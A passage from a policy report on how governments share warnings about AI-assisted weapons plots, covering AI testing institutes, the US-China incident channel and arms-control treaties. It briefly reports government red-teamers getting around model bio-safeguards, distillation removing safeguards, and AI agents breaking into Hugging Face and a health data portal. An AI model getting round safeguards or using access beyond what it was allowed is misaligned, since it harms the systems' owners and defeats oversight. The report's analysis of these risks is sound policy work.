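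Employees may also report a problem when their company does not. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but New York's RAISE Act does not. California officials can forward an employee's report to the federal government.

### What the British and American testers share

An AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. The UK AI Security Institute has a team working on chemical and biological misuse. It measures how much a model could help someone do dangerous laboratory work and how hard the model's safeguards are to get past. In December 2025 the institute reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. But the time its experts needed to get around the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between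 two models released six months apart.

Through this testing, a government already gives a foreign company information about weapons safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI described how the British testers had attacked the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave them access to systems not open to ordinary customers, and they sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, some of which led to fixes. The British did not have to identify suspects or reveal intelligence, and the company had a strong interest in hearing about the faults.

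The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Its tasks include assessing risks from biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Under an earlier name, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. Meserole cites a Guardian report that the government reached similar agreements with more companies in May 2026.

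In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. This is voluntary too. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finished its testing framework by the beginning of August but kept it confidential. Neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results or even confirm that a company took part. The public and smaller allied governments without a private channel to the US government therefore can't tell which weapons risks the tests cover.

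In the autumn, the White House and several leading companies followed with a voluntary document, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes it as a path towards self-regulation and considers it largely positive, although it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Three of the companies also hope to launch an AI safety standards organisation, without government oversight, by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

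The British and American institutes also work directly with each other. Their governments signed an agreement in April 2024 to develop tests together. Later that year, the institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release, and published reports on both. The tests covered biological abilities, so the two governments shared results that bear directly on weapons of mass destruction. The reports contain nothing about individual users.

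### The wider network

A larger group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, began to form after a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists the members as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU's AI Office. Kenya had joined by the first meeting, in San Francisco that November. China was not a member, though Belfield notes that it had committed to setting up an institute. In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

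The network's early joint tests covered less dangerous subjects than the British and American ones, and none focused on weapons of mass destruction. In a November 2024 pilot, testers from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran the same tests of general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages on one of Meta's open-weight models. The next exercise examined how well safeguards worked in different languages. Another, in 2025, covered agents that might leak private data, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks.

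These were reasonable subjects for a new group. The testers wanted to know why two teams can get different scores from the same model, and they could find out with harmless questions. Test questions about viruses or nerve agents could themselves be dangerous, so sharing them with more governments would increase the risk of a leak. Still, most members probably learned more about how to test than about how close any model was to helping a terrorist.

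### What allied intelligence services have made public

The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, which have shared intelligence since the early Cold War. Cybersecurity agencies from all five issued joint guidance in April 2024 on deploying AI systems securely. It explains how organisations can protect models and data from intruders, which would help prevent a hostile group from obtaining a powerful model. The guidance doesn't describe how the five countries would warn each other about someone using a model to make a weapon.

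Some members have discussed the subject separately. In a 2024 report on AI and CBRN threats, the US Department of Homeland Security warned that AI could lower the barriers for attackers at every skill level. Reports like this show that officials take the danger seriously, but not whether they exchange information about suspects. Agencies would normally keep such exchanges secret, so public documents don't show how often they happen.

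Hersman mentions the Five Eyes only as possible later partners in an American centre where government and companies would share intelligence on AI threats. She thinks the United States should start from the existing link between CAISI and the British institute, because a fully joint organisation would take too long to negotiate. Even the Five Eyes would first have to deal with export controls, which restrict sharing sensitive weapons-related knowledge with foreigners, including allies.

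### Who and what is left out

Companies also complain that governments tell them too little in return. Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, argues that companies need government intelligence to design safeguards against real attackers, but most of it stays classified. Her complaint applies more to biology than to nuclear weapons, where the NNSA told Anthropic enough to build a classifier.

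Security clearances are one obstacle. Hersman expects few company employees to get them, because the process is slow and open only to US citizens, while AI companies employ many foreigners. An official could brief a handful of cleared engineers, but they might be unable to tell their colleagues why a filter had to change. A report with the source removed would often be enough, because someone building a filter mainly needs to know what to look for.

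The law can also discourage companies from telling the government what they find. Hersman writes that a developer could face civil penalties or criminal liability for transmitting test results that fall under export controls. A company that discovers its model is good at designing something dangerous may therefore decide it is safer not to report this, even though the controls are meant to stop the spread of weapons. Legislators could correct this by protecting good-faith reports to named officials.

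Hersman and Meserole disagree about the remedy. Meserole wants governments to strengthen the channels they have, because building on trusted relationships is faster than creating new institutions. Hersman replies that existing bodies lack the legal powers, secure computers and cleared staff to handle secret intelligence. Existing channels seem good enough for jailbreaks and other technical flaws, though Meserole has an interest in them as the Forum's director. Hersman has the better case on classified information about attackers. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave agencies 120 days to build partnerships with companies to share threat intelligence, but Hersman considered it too focused on cyberattacks and too reliant on temporary arrangements.

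Many developers are outside the Forum's agreement. Elon Musk's xAI, France's Mistral and the Chinese developers were not members in mid-2026. Meserole also warns about distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. This can pass on the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards. If the developer then releases the new model openly, someone planning an attack can use it without any Forum company noticing.

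DNA suppliers and equipment dealers aren't part of the Forum either, and the incident-reporting laws cover only AI developers. Nobody in these channels can therefore compare an AI company's alarm with a suspicious purchase, which is a serious weakness. In the four-country plot, the company in B might share a jailbreak with its competitors and its test results with two governments while the supplier in C continues to prepare the man's order.

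Countries without a leading AI company or a strong institute are worst placed. Hersman writes that the United States and the United Kingdom already know far more about these dangers than most other states, and she expects the gap to grow as foreigners get less access to frontier models. China is outside the institutes' network, but it has agreed with the United States on a separate incident channel. A country with neither close allies nor its own channel would depend on someone abroad choosing to warn it.

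## What have the United States and China agreed?

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks about AI and to set up an incident channel, a standing line for warning each other of serious events involving AI. Either government could in principle use the channel to warn the other that someone is using a model to make a weapon, but neither appears to have said publicly that it will. Their only public understanding on AI and weapons of mass destruction is about who decides to use a nuclear weapon.

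### From Geneva to Busan

President Biden and President Xi Jinping discussed the subject in Woodside, California, in November 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed convinced that the two countries needed an emergency channel for AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to pursue the idea. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Americans arrived hopeful and raised the danger of runaway AI. The Chinese officials treated this danger as theoretical and soon turned to American export controls, which Beijing saw as an attempt to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security advisor, said the Chinese naturally view American proposals to limit a capability "as being a trap".

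Zheng Lefeng, who takes part in an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI, blames the two sides more equally, attributing the lack of results to different perceptions of the threat, different policies and the political transition in the United States. The two accounts are compatible, and both suggest that the delegations came to discuss different problems. Neither mentions terrorists, though the two governments might have found it easier to agree on that subject.

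Biden and Xi reached an understanding in Lima, Peru, that November. Zheng describes it as being about "maintaining human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons". The Los Angeles Times describes it more broadly, as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. That would also rule out AI in the systems that detect missiles and carry orders, whereas Zheng's version only requires a person to make the final decision. Zheng calls the understanding largely symbolic. It covers the two states' own arsenals, so it does nothing to stop a terrorist. Sullivan still valued it because it showed that the two countries could agree on something about AI. He urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue but found it uninterested.

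Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in the autumn of 2025. Zheng writes that the meeting produced an explicit call for more cooperation on AI. The leaders did not agree to launch a new dialogue until the following spring.

### The "protocol" of May 2026

Anthropic's Mythos, an American model, revived the talks. Its hacking abilities alarmed officials in both capitals, according to the Los Angeles Times. Shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, a senior American official said the White House wanted a channel for discussing AI but had not decided how formal it should be.

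In a television interview on 14 May, during the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (quoted in Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). This seems to be the closest that a senior official of either country has come to publicly addressing AI misuse by terrorists.

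A US-China agreement on monitoring AI misuse for weapons of mass destruction is still some way off. Keeping criminals from obtaining a powerful model is a different task from stopping an ordinary customer who wants help making a deadly virus. Officials at the time were also thinking mainly of cyberattacks. AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* reports their fear that criminals or terrorists would use the AI model Mythos to disrupt markets and the financial system. In an interview about the talks, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised to put "US best practices, US values" into the models and "roll those out to the world". China would find it hard to sign a protocol on those terms without appearing to accept American rules.

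The Chinese description was more modest. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says that the two presidents held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue. Neither government appears to have published a protocol since.

### The September dialogue and the incident channel

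Each side attributed the other's interest in talks to weakness. Bessent said in May that China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said before the September summit that Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former American officials' view that dialogue would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to say as little as possible.

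Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the proposal left out export controls on chips, the subject that had derailed the Geneva talks. Beijing had not yet answered. Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry confirmed that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

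The trade talks were a convenient place to start because senior officials from both countries were already meeting there. But the talks are poorly suited to handling warnings about weapons, since finance and commerce officials don't investigate terrorists or run disease laboratories, and a dispute over tariffs could interrupt the dialogue. The trade truce was due to expire on 10 November until the governments extended it by two months.

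Xi's state visit to Washington produced the main written agreement. The White House described it on 25 September, and China did so the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two texts side by side, and they are almost identical. Both announce a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The next exchange is expected "by" November in the American version and "in" November in the Chinese one. The American version also uses "super intelligence (SI)", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese version keeps "AI". China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

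Neither text defines an incident or specifies what a government must do when one occurs, a more serious problem than the harmless difference in names. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that outsiders did not know which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what a notice would contain. Neither text mentions biological weapons, terrorists or deliberate misuse of any kind.

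Another item in the Chinese text is closer to the cooperation that stopping a weapons plot would require. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) describes recent joint cases involving new psychoactive drugs and the precursor chemicals used to make them. Police in the two countries arrested dozens of suspects, so they must have exchanged fairly specific information about people and shipments. A chemical weapons plot could leave similar traces, so an American official with a suspicious Chinese order might do better to contact the drug investigators than to use the new AI channel.

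### Shenzhen and after

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him as wanting to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". On the same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that officials had talked at a technical level but that there was nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, a week later, no public statement had explained who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

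Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier the US Commerce Department had restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing had objected. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication on AI's safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. The day after the meeting, Bessent said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, found that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

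Trump told reporters, also on 20 November, that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would be or when the governments would negotiate them. At the Shenzhen summit he had said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Guardrails between two governments might not count as globalist, but the remark suggests that Washington would resist extending them to more countries.

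| Summit in 2026 | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A "protocol" on best practices to keep models from non-state actors (Bessent, in an interview) | An intergovernmental dialogue on AI (as described by Tsinghua's research centre) |
| Washington, September | A dialogue on "SI" and a channel for "SI incidents" (White House text) | A dialogue on "AI" and a channel for "AI incidents" (official text) |
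| Shenzhen, November | No major military operation without a human involved (Bessent, in an interview); "joint guardrails" (Trump, to reporters) | Closer communication on safety risks, with AI always under human control (Xi, in the official account) |

Only the September agreement has matching texts from both governments. In May and November, American officials claimed more than the Chinese accounts confirm, as has happened on other subjects. After the May summit, the White House said the presidents had agreed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon, but Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) found that Chinese statements did not affirm this. In September, however, China said in its text that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons. Chinese silence is therefore weak evidence that an American claim is false, though it does mean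 that nobody can yet hold Beijing to the claim.

By late November, neither government appeared to have announced that the new dialogue had met as a separate body, or who would attend it. They may count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen, or the technical talks that Rubio mentioned, as the promised exchange. Trump and Xi also met President Putin of Russia in Shenzhen, and the three agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) does not link that agreement to AI.

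### What a working channel needs

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA what the two governments would have to do, beyond announcing a channel, to make it work in an emergency. They would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and would probably need technical staff for the job. He added that the channel's durability would depend on how the governments protect sensitive information.

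To see why each part matters, suppose the man in the four-country plot lives in China and has been questioning a California company's model. The company's reviewer closes his account, but state law doesn't require her to report him, so the US government may have no information to send to China. China would have the same problem with a plotter in Ohio who used a Chinese company's chatbot, unless Chinese rules required the company to report him.

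If the company does report the man, an official in Washington needs to know whether the case is serious enough to report to Beijing. A workable threshold might require that a human reviewer has found credible signs of an attempt to make a weapon, and that the user, a supplier or the likely target is in the other country. Automatic flags would be a useless threshold because nearly all of them would concern innocent people, and waiting until somebody falls ill would be far too late. China has separately proposed graded risk levels for AI, which the negotiators could build on.

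The official also needs someone to call. Triolo suggests that the staff could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. They would have to understand the technical report well enough to explain it and know which police force or health laboratory should get it next. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach the two leaders. Most reports of suspicious chatbot users should not reach them, so the channel would work better with a low-level desk that handles routine warnings and has the authority to alert senior officials at any hour.

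How much Washington reveals in a warning depends on what Beijing may do with the information. The governments could agree in advance who may read a warning, whether the police may use it as evidence and how long anyone may keep the name it contains. Even then, Washington would probably first send a short message without revealing its source, and ask whether Chinese police wanted to know more.

The two countries' military channels show that they can keep up this sort of routine, but also that they can abandon it. Their armed forces have discussed safety at sea under an agreement signed in 1998. These meetings stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*. Beijing also suspended cooperation on drugs in August 2022. A separate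 working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). If either government treats the AI channel as a favour it can withdraw, the channel may fail during a crisis. A written promise to keep warnings about weapons plots separate from other disputes would demand little of either government, but it might not survive a crisis over Taiwan.

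### Would a weapons plot count as an "incident"?

Most public discussion of the channel has concerned AI systems getting out of control. One likely trigger for using it, according to Triolo, is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Similar breaches had happened recently. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

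Sisson's definition is wider. She told VOA that incidents could be accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research, or deliberate attacks using AI. The second category would include a terrorist releasing a virus he had made with a chatbot's help, but not the same man six weeks earlier, when his chatbot account had been closed and he had an incubator but had not yet attacked anyone.

Official descriptions don't settle the matter either. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) describes the American proposal in September as a way to flag incidents that threaten national security, which an attempt to make a biological weapon surely does. According to EconoTimes, Bessent wants either side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents "involving its models". This would cover the American model that the man in China was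 using. It fits open-weight models badly, because China has no way of seeing someone in Ohio who runs a Chinese model on his own computer. American police might find him and want to tell Beijing how he had used the model, but Chinese officials could easily take that as a complaint about a competitor's product.

Under the public wording, a successful attack would probably count as an incident, but a plot stopped early might not. Officials under pressure tend to read an unclear duty narrowly, particularly if sharing too much information could end their careers. The governments could remove the doubt by adding a sentence stating that credible attempts by non-state actors to make a weapon count as incidents even if no harm has occurred. Bessent's remark in May suggests that Washington would not object in principle. The two governments would find it harder to agree on what to do when the suspect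 works for a state institute, as several of the scientists in Anthropic's biological cases did.

### The unofficial groundwork

Researchers have already discussed in some detail the questions the governments have left open. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. It is a Track II dialogue, meaning that the participants don't represent their governments and can try out ideas without committing anyone. In 2026 four of the participants published essays on AI misuse by non-state actors.

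Chan makes three proposals. He wants common safety guidelines for models, including limits on answers to chemical and biological questions. These would prevent "safety arbitrage", in which a plotter picks whichever country's AI system has the weakest safeguards. He also wants the two countries to share information about people who have tried to misuse models, including their typical prompts, patterns of behaviour and possible identities. Finally, he proposes an emergency line, which could help if an attacker made an attack look as though it came from the other country. The September agreement covers only the emergency line. Chan told VOA that he expected the governments to focus on serious harm, which is also much narrower than his proposal to share information about attempts.

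Michael O'Hanlon, also of Brookings, supports these ideas but doubts that they will be enough. He thinks they are likely to deter or detect illicit activity only if the major powers act with a shared purpose and don't use advanced technologies against one another. He ends by urging China and Taiwan to find a way to coexist that both can accept. O'Hanlon is probably right that broad cooperation will stay fragile while a war over Taiwan is possible. But a settlement over Taiwan is far too much to require before the United States and China warn each other about terrorists, since the joint drug cases went ahead without one.

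Qi Haotian's essay sets three conditions for cooperation: it should deal with specific dangers and leave political values aside, proceed in small steps, and not hold back legitimate development. As first steps, Qi suggests that the two countries adopt basic safeguards in parallel, that regulators and research institutes hold limited technical exchanges, and that experts work through scenarios together. Qi does not suggest sharing suspects' names. This caution makes sense, because the governments could take all of the suggested steps without revealing a source. The condition about development will be the hardest for Washington, because China can object that American chip controls already violate it.

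Zheng argues that an agreement between two states is not enough, because malicious users can move to whichever country regulates AI least. Controls on nuclear weapons worked partly because governments could guard the materials, whereas AI models are easy to copy. Zheng therefore wants Washington and Beijing to agree on "red lines" and then promote them through regional bodies and the United Nations. Zheng also concludes that controls on materials can't achieve meaningful non-proliferation for AI. That goes too far for weapons, because someone planning an attack with the help of a perfect chatbot would still need DNA, chemicals or radioactive material, which governments can monitor. But Zheng is right that two states are not enough, since two of the four countries in the invented plot would learn nothing from a channel between the United States and China.

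The Nuclear Threat Initiative has also issued a joint statement on biosecurity with a Chinese partner. Like the essays, it binds neither government, but it shows that organisations in the two countries can sign the same text on biology, which the official AI agreements don't mention.

### Low expectations and the American lead

Many American analysts expect little from the official talks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results in September may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He argues that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He still sees some value in each government learning how the other understands the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that this conversation was the most realistic short-term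 goal, and Sisson expected no major breakthrough in November. These forecasts have held up reasonably well so far.

In May, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that American policymakers gave almost no support to formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-take-all race. Four months later the administration announced a formal dialogue, but officials still saw AI as a race. Bessent said in May that the talks were possible because the United States was in the lead, and in November that keeping this lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted in Global Times, concludes that Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

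Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, urges Washington to approach AI diplomacy with "clear-eyed expectations". The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing wins concessions by presenting itself as behind, and Washington later regrets them, as happened when China joined the World Trade Organization. That is a real risk in negotiations over chips or over limits on what developers may build. But a country gives up almost no technological advantage by warning the other that someone in Shenzhen or Chicago is trying to grow a dangerous virus. It may reveal how it found the person, but that risk would exist whichever country had the better models.

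## Which treaties, UN rules and norms already apply?

Governments have already outlawed the weapons that a plotter might build with a chatbot's help, and these bans apply whatever tools the plotter uses. But diplomats wrote most of them to restrain states, and very few require a government that learns of a plot abroad to warn the country at risk.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, or to pass them to anyone. The convention has had 189 members since May 2025, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). It binds only states, so a private person can't break it, but Article IV requires each member to prohibit and prevent biological weapons on its own territory. Arguably,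 a government fails in this duty if it lets an AI company teach customers to grow dangerous viruses. The members have never agreed on what the duty requires of such a company.

Members have also agreed to report every year on matters such as their high-security laboratories, vaccine factories and unusual outbreaks of disease. Many don't, and even a complete set of reports wouldn't cover suspicious customers. A member that suspects another of cheating can call for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. Russia did both in 2022 over its accusations about laboratories in Ukraine. The Council voted down its request for an investigation, which the United States, one of the accused, could have vetoed anyway.

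The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, calls it "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings". Fluegel explains that the equipment and processes for making a medicine can also produce a weapon, so an observer can't immediately tell which is being made. Negotiators worked for years on a protocol for checking compliance, but the United States refused to support it in 2001 and the talks stopped.

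Inspectors would have been of limited help with the four-country plot, because they visit places that governments declare, and no government would have declared a man's home with a used incubator in it. They could be much more useful when a suspicious user works for a state institute, because an inspection is a recognised way to ask questions without accusing anyone.

#### A working group with five days left

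In 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) created a working group to strengthen the treaty. Its mandate includes verification, scientific advice and help for poorer members, and allows for "possible legally-binding measures", according to a transcript from the United Nations (2026). The group works by consensus, so any one member can block a decision. Russia and Iran have raised most of the recent objections to the general direction of the talks, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports on the August 2026 session.

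By the end of that session, 93.5% of the draft report had at least provisional agreement. That figure overstates progress because it includes text that delegates had accepted only in informal talks, and on the session's first day several delegations refused to confirm paragraphs they had accepted informally. Even the formally agreed paragraphs bind nobody unless the members accept the whole report. Some of the hardest issues remain unsettled, such as trade restrictions and whether the new bodies must decide everything by consensus.

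The working group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. The annual meeting of all members follows on 14 to 16 December. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) describes how the 2025 annual meeting opened and closed on the same day after Russian objections to procedure. If the group finishes, its report goes to a review conference in 2027. Today's AI models will be long out of date by the following conference, in 2032, but the chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, warned in August that some decisions might have to wait until then if the group doesn't finish.

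The most useful item in the draft for AI is a scientific advisory mechanism that would report to members every year. Meyer opened the August session by citing recent work in which researchers used AI to design viruses unknown in nature, and said that members' understanding could fall behind the technology. The mechanism could help them keep up, but it would deal with trends in science and would have no role in passing on a suspect's name.

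#### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". This surprised diplomats because the United States had resisted verification for more than two decades. Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to Fluegel.

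Little has come of it. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a blog post by a specialist who has attended the convention's meetings for 29 years, notes that the passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech and that the White House published no plan. In October the United States (2025) told a General Assembly committee that it wanted "a suite of trustworthy 21st century tools", a vaguer goal than a verification system. Five days later, the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) predicted that AI would increase confidence in arms control agreements but did not explain how.

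The American delegation submitted no working paper to the December 2025 meetings but held a lunchtime event, advertised in the flyer *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025). Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and improve the screening of DNA orders. According to The Trench, he mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and didn't connect it with AI. At the August 2026 session, the American delegation raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the draft's text on verification.

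Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI can't create a verification regime that the convention's members haven't agreed to, but can improve how they collect, compare and interpret information. That seems right, because software might detect that a laboratory had stopped publishing or had bought unusual equipment, but somebody would still need permission to inspect it. Members would also have to trust whoever built the software. Lentzos (2025), in *Statement on Biological Weapons*, welcomes the interest in AI but insists that any such system must strengthen confidence among members.

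DiNanno's more modest suggestions, monitoring supply chains and screening DNA orders, would do more against a lone plotter than a system for verifying states would. Both can catch an individual, and neither requires a new treaty. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismisses calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons as "disconnected from reality". The working group's record supports him on new binding rules, since members have needed four years to get this far on advice and reporting. The existing convention can still help, because every member has already accepted a duty to prevent these weapons at home.

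### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997 and has 193 members, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. It forbids members to develop, make, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help "anyone" else do so. The Biological Weapons Convention's clause on assistance refers to helping states and international organisations. Members of the chemical convention must make the acts it forbids crimes for people on their territory and for their citizens abroad.

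The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW visits chemical plants and collects yearly declarations from governments about listed chemicals, including imports and exports. Because the system is designed around industry, it is much better at detecting a factory than a person buying a few bottles of chemicals. It is still the largest regular exchange of information under any treaty on chemical or biological weapons, and it gives customs services somewhere to raise mismatches between one country's exports and another's imports.

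The ban is wider than the lists. It covers any toxic chemical that somebody intends to use as a poison, including new ones. In 2022, researchers at a small American drug company reported that their software had proposed 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in less than six hours, some of them known nerve agents and others new. The researchers made none of them, and making a weapon takes much more than a design. But a new molecule made for an attack would be illegal immediately, even though it would not be on any list that suppliers or customs officers check.

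The OPCW has so far studied AI but not made rules about it. It held a conference on the subject in Morocco in 2024, funded research on how AI could help its work, and then set up a temporary working group of scientists. None of these steps requires AI developers to block questions or governments to report them.

Some members want the OPCW to do more. In October 2026, the British government asked members to update the verification system for new technology, including through the review conference in 2028 (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*). At the annual conference a month later, it said AI could help with peaceful chemistry and verification but "could also change the nature and prevalence of the threat" (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference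 of the States Parties*). Governments that want the OPCW to deal with AI misuse can therefore aim for the 2028 review conference, though it is rather distant.

### Resolution 1540, clause by clause

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, shortly after the exposure of a Pakistani scientist's private trade in nuclear technology. Of the existing rules, it best fits the case of a lone attacker, because it specifically addresses non-state actors and binds every UN member, including those that have joined neither convention. It covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but not radiological ones.

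| Clause | What every state must do | Could it cover help from AI? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give no support to non-state actors who seek these weapons | Yes, if a government knowingly supplies the help |
| 2 | Outlaw making, acquiring or using the weapons, and assisting or financing such attempts | Yes for the plotter; for a developer, probably only if it knew |
| 3(a) and (b) | Account for, secure and physically protect "related materials" | Perhaps, if the state has put the model or data on a control list |
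| 3(c) and (d) | Police trafficking and control exports of related materials | Yes for the parcels; perhaps for the model |
| 8(d) | Work with industry and the public (a request, with no obligation) | Yes |

Clause 1 applies to governments, so a state laboratory would clearly violate it by giving a terrorist group a model trained on weapons data. The case is different for a government that only allows a company to publish an open-weight model, because it isn't supporting any particular group, even if a terrorist later downloads a copy.

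Clause 2 covers the man in the four-country plot because he is trying to make a biological weapon, wherever he got his advice. Whether it also covers the AI company depends on the meaning of "assist". The company counts as a non-state actor, which the resolution defines as any person or entity that isn't acting under a state's lawful authority. But criminal law normally requires an accomplice to know what he is helping with, and a company doesn't know that when its model automatically answers one of millions of biology questions. It would be harder to excuse a company whose reviewer had read the conversation, recognised a plot and left the account open.

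Whether clause 3 covers an AI model depends on what "related materials" means. The resolution's definition includes technology that could be used to design or produce the weapons, if a treaty, a multilateral arrangement or a national control list covers it. A government could therefore bring a dangerous model under clause 3 by adding it to its own control list. A partial precedent is the Biden administration's January 2025 rule, which added the parameters of the most powerful closed models to the American export control list. The rule left out open-weight models, which are the hardest to control, and the Trump administration dropped it four months later.

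A follow-up resolution from 2016 is more relevant. It encourages states to control information that could be used for these weapons, and technology that passes between countries without physical shipment. A chatbot's answer to a foreign user fits that description well. But this provision is not binding, and the Council presumably had transfers such as e-mailed blueprints in mind.

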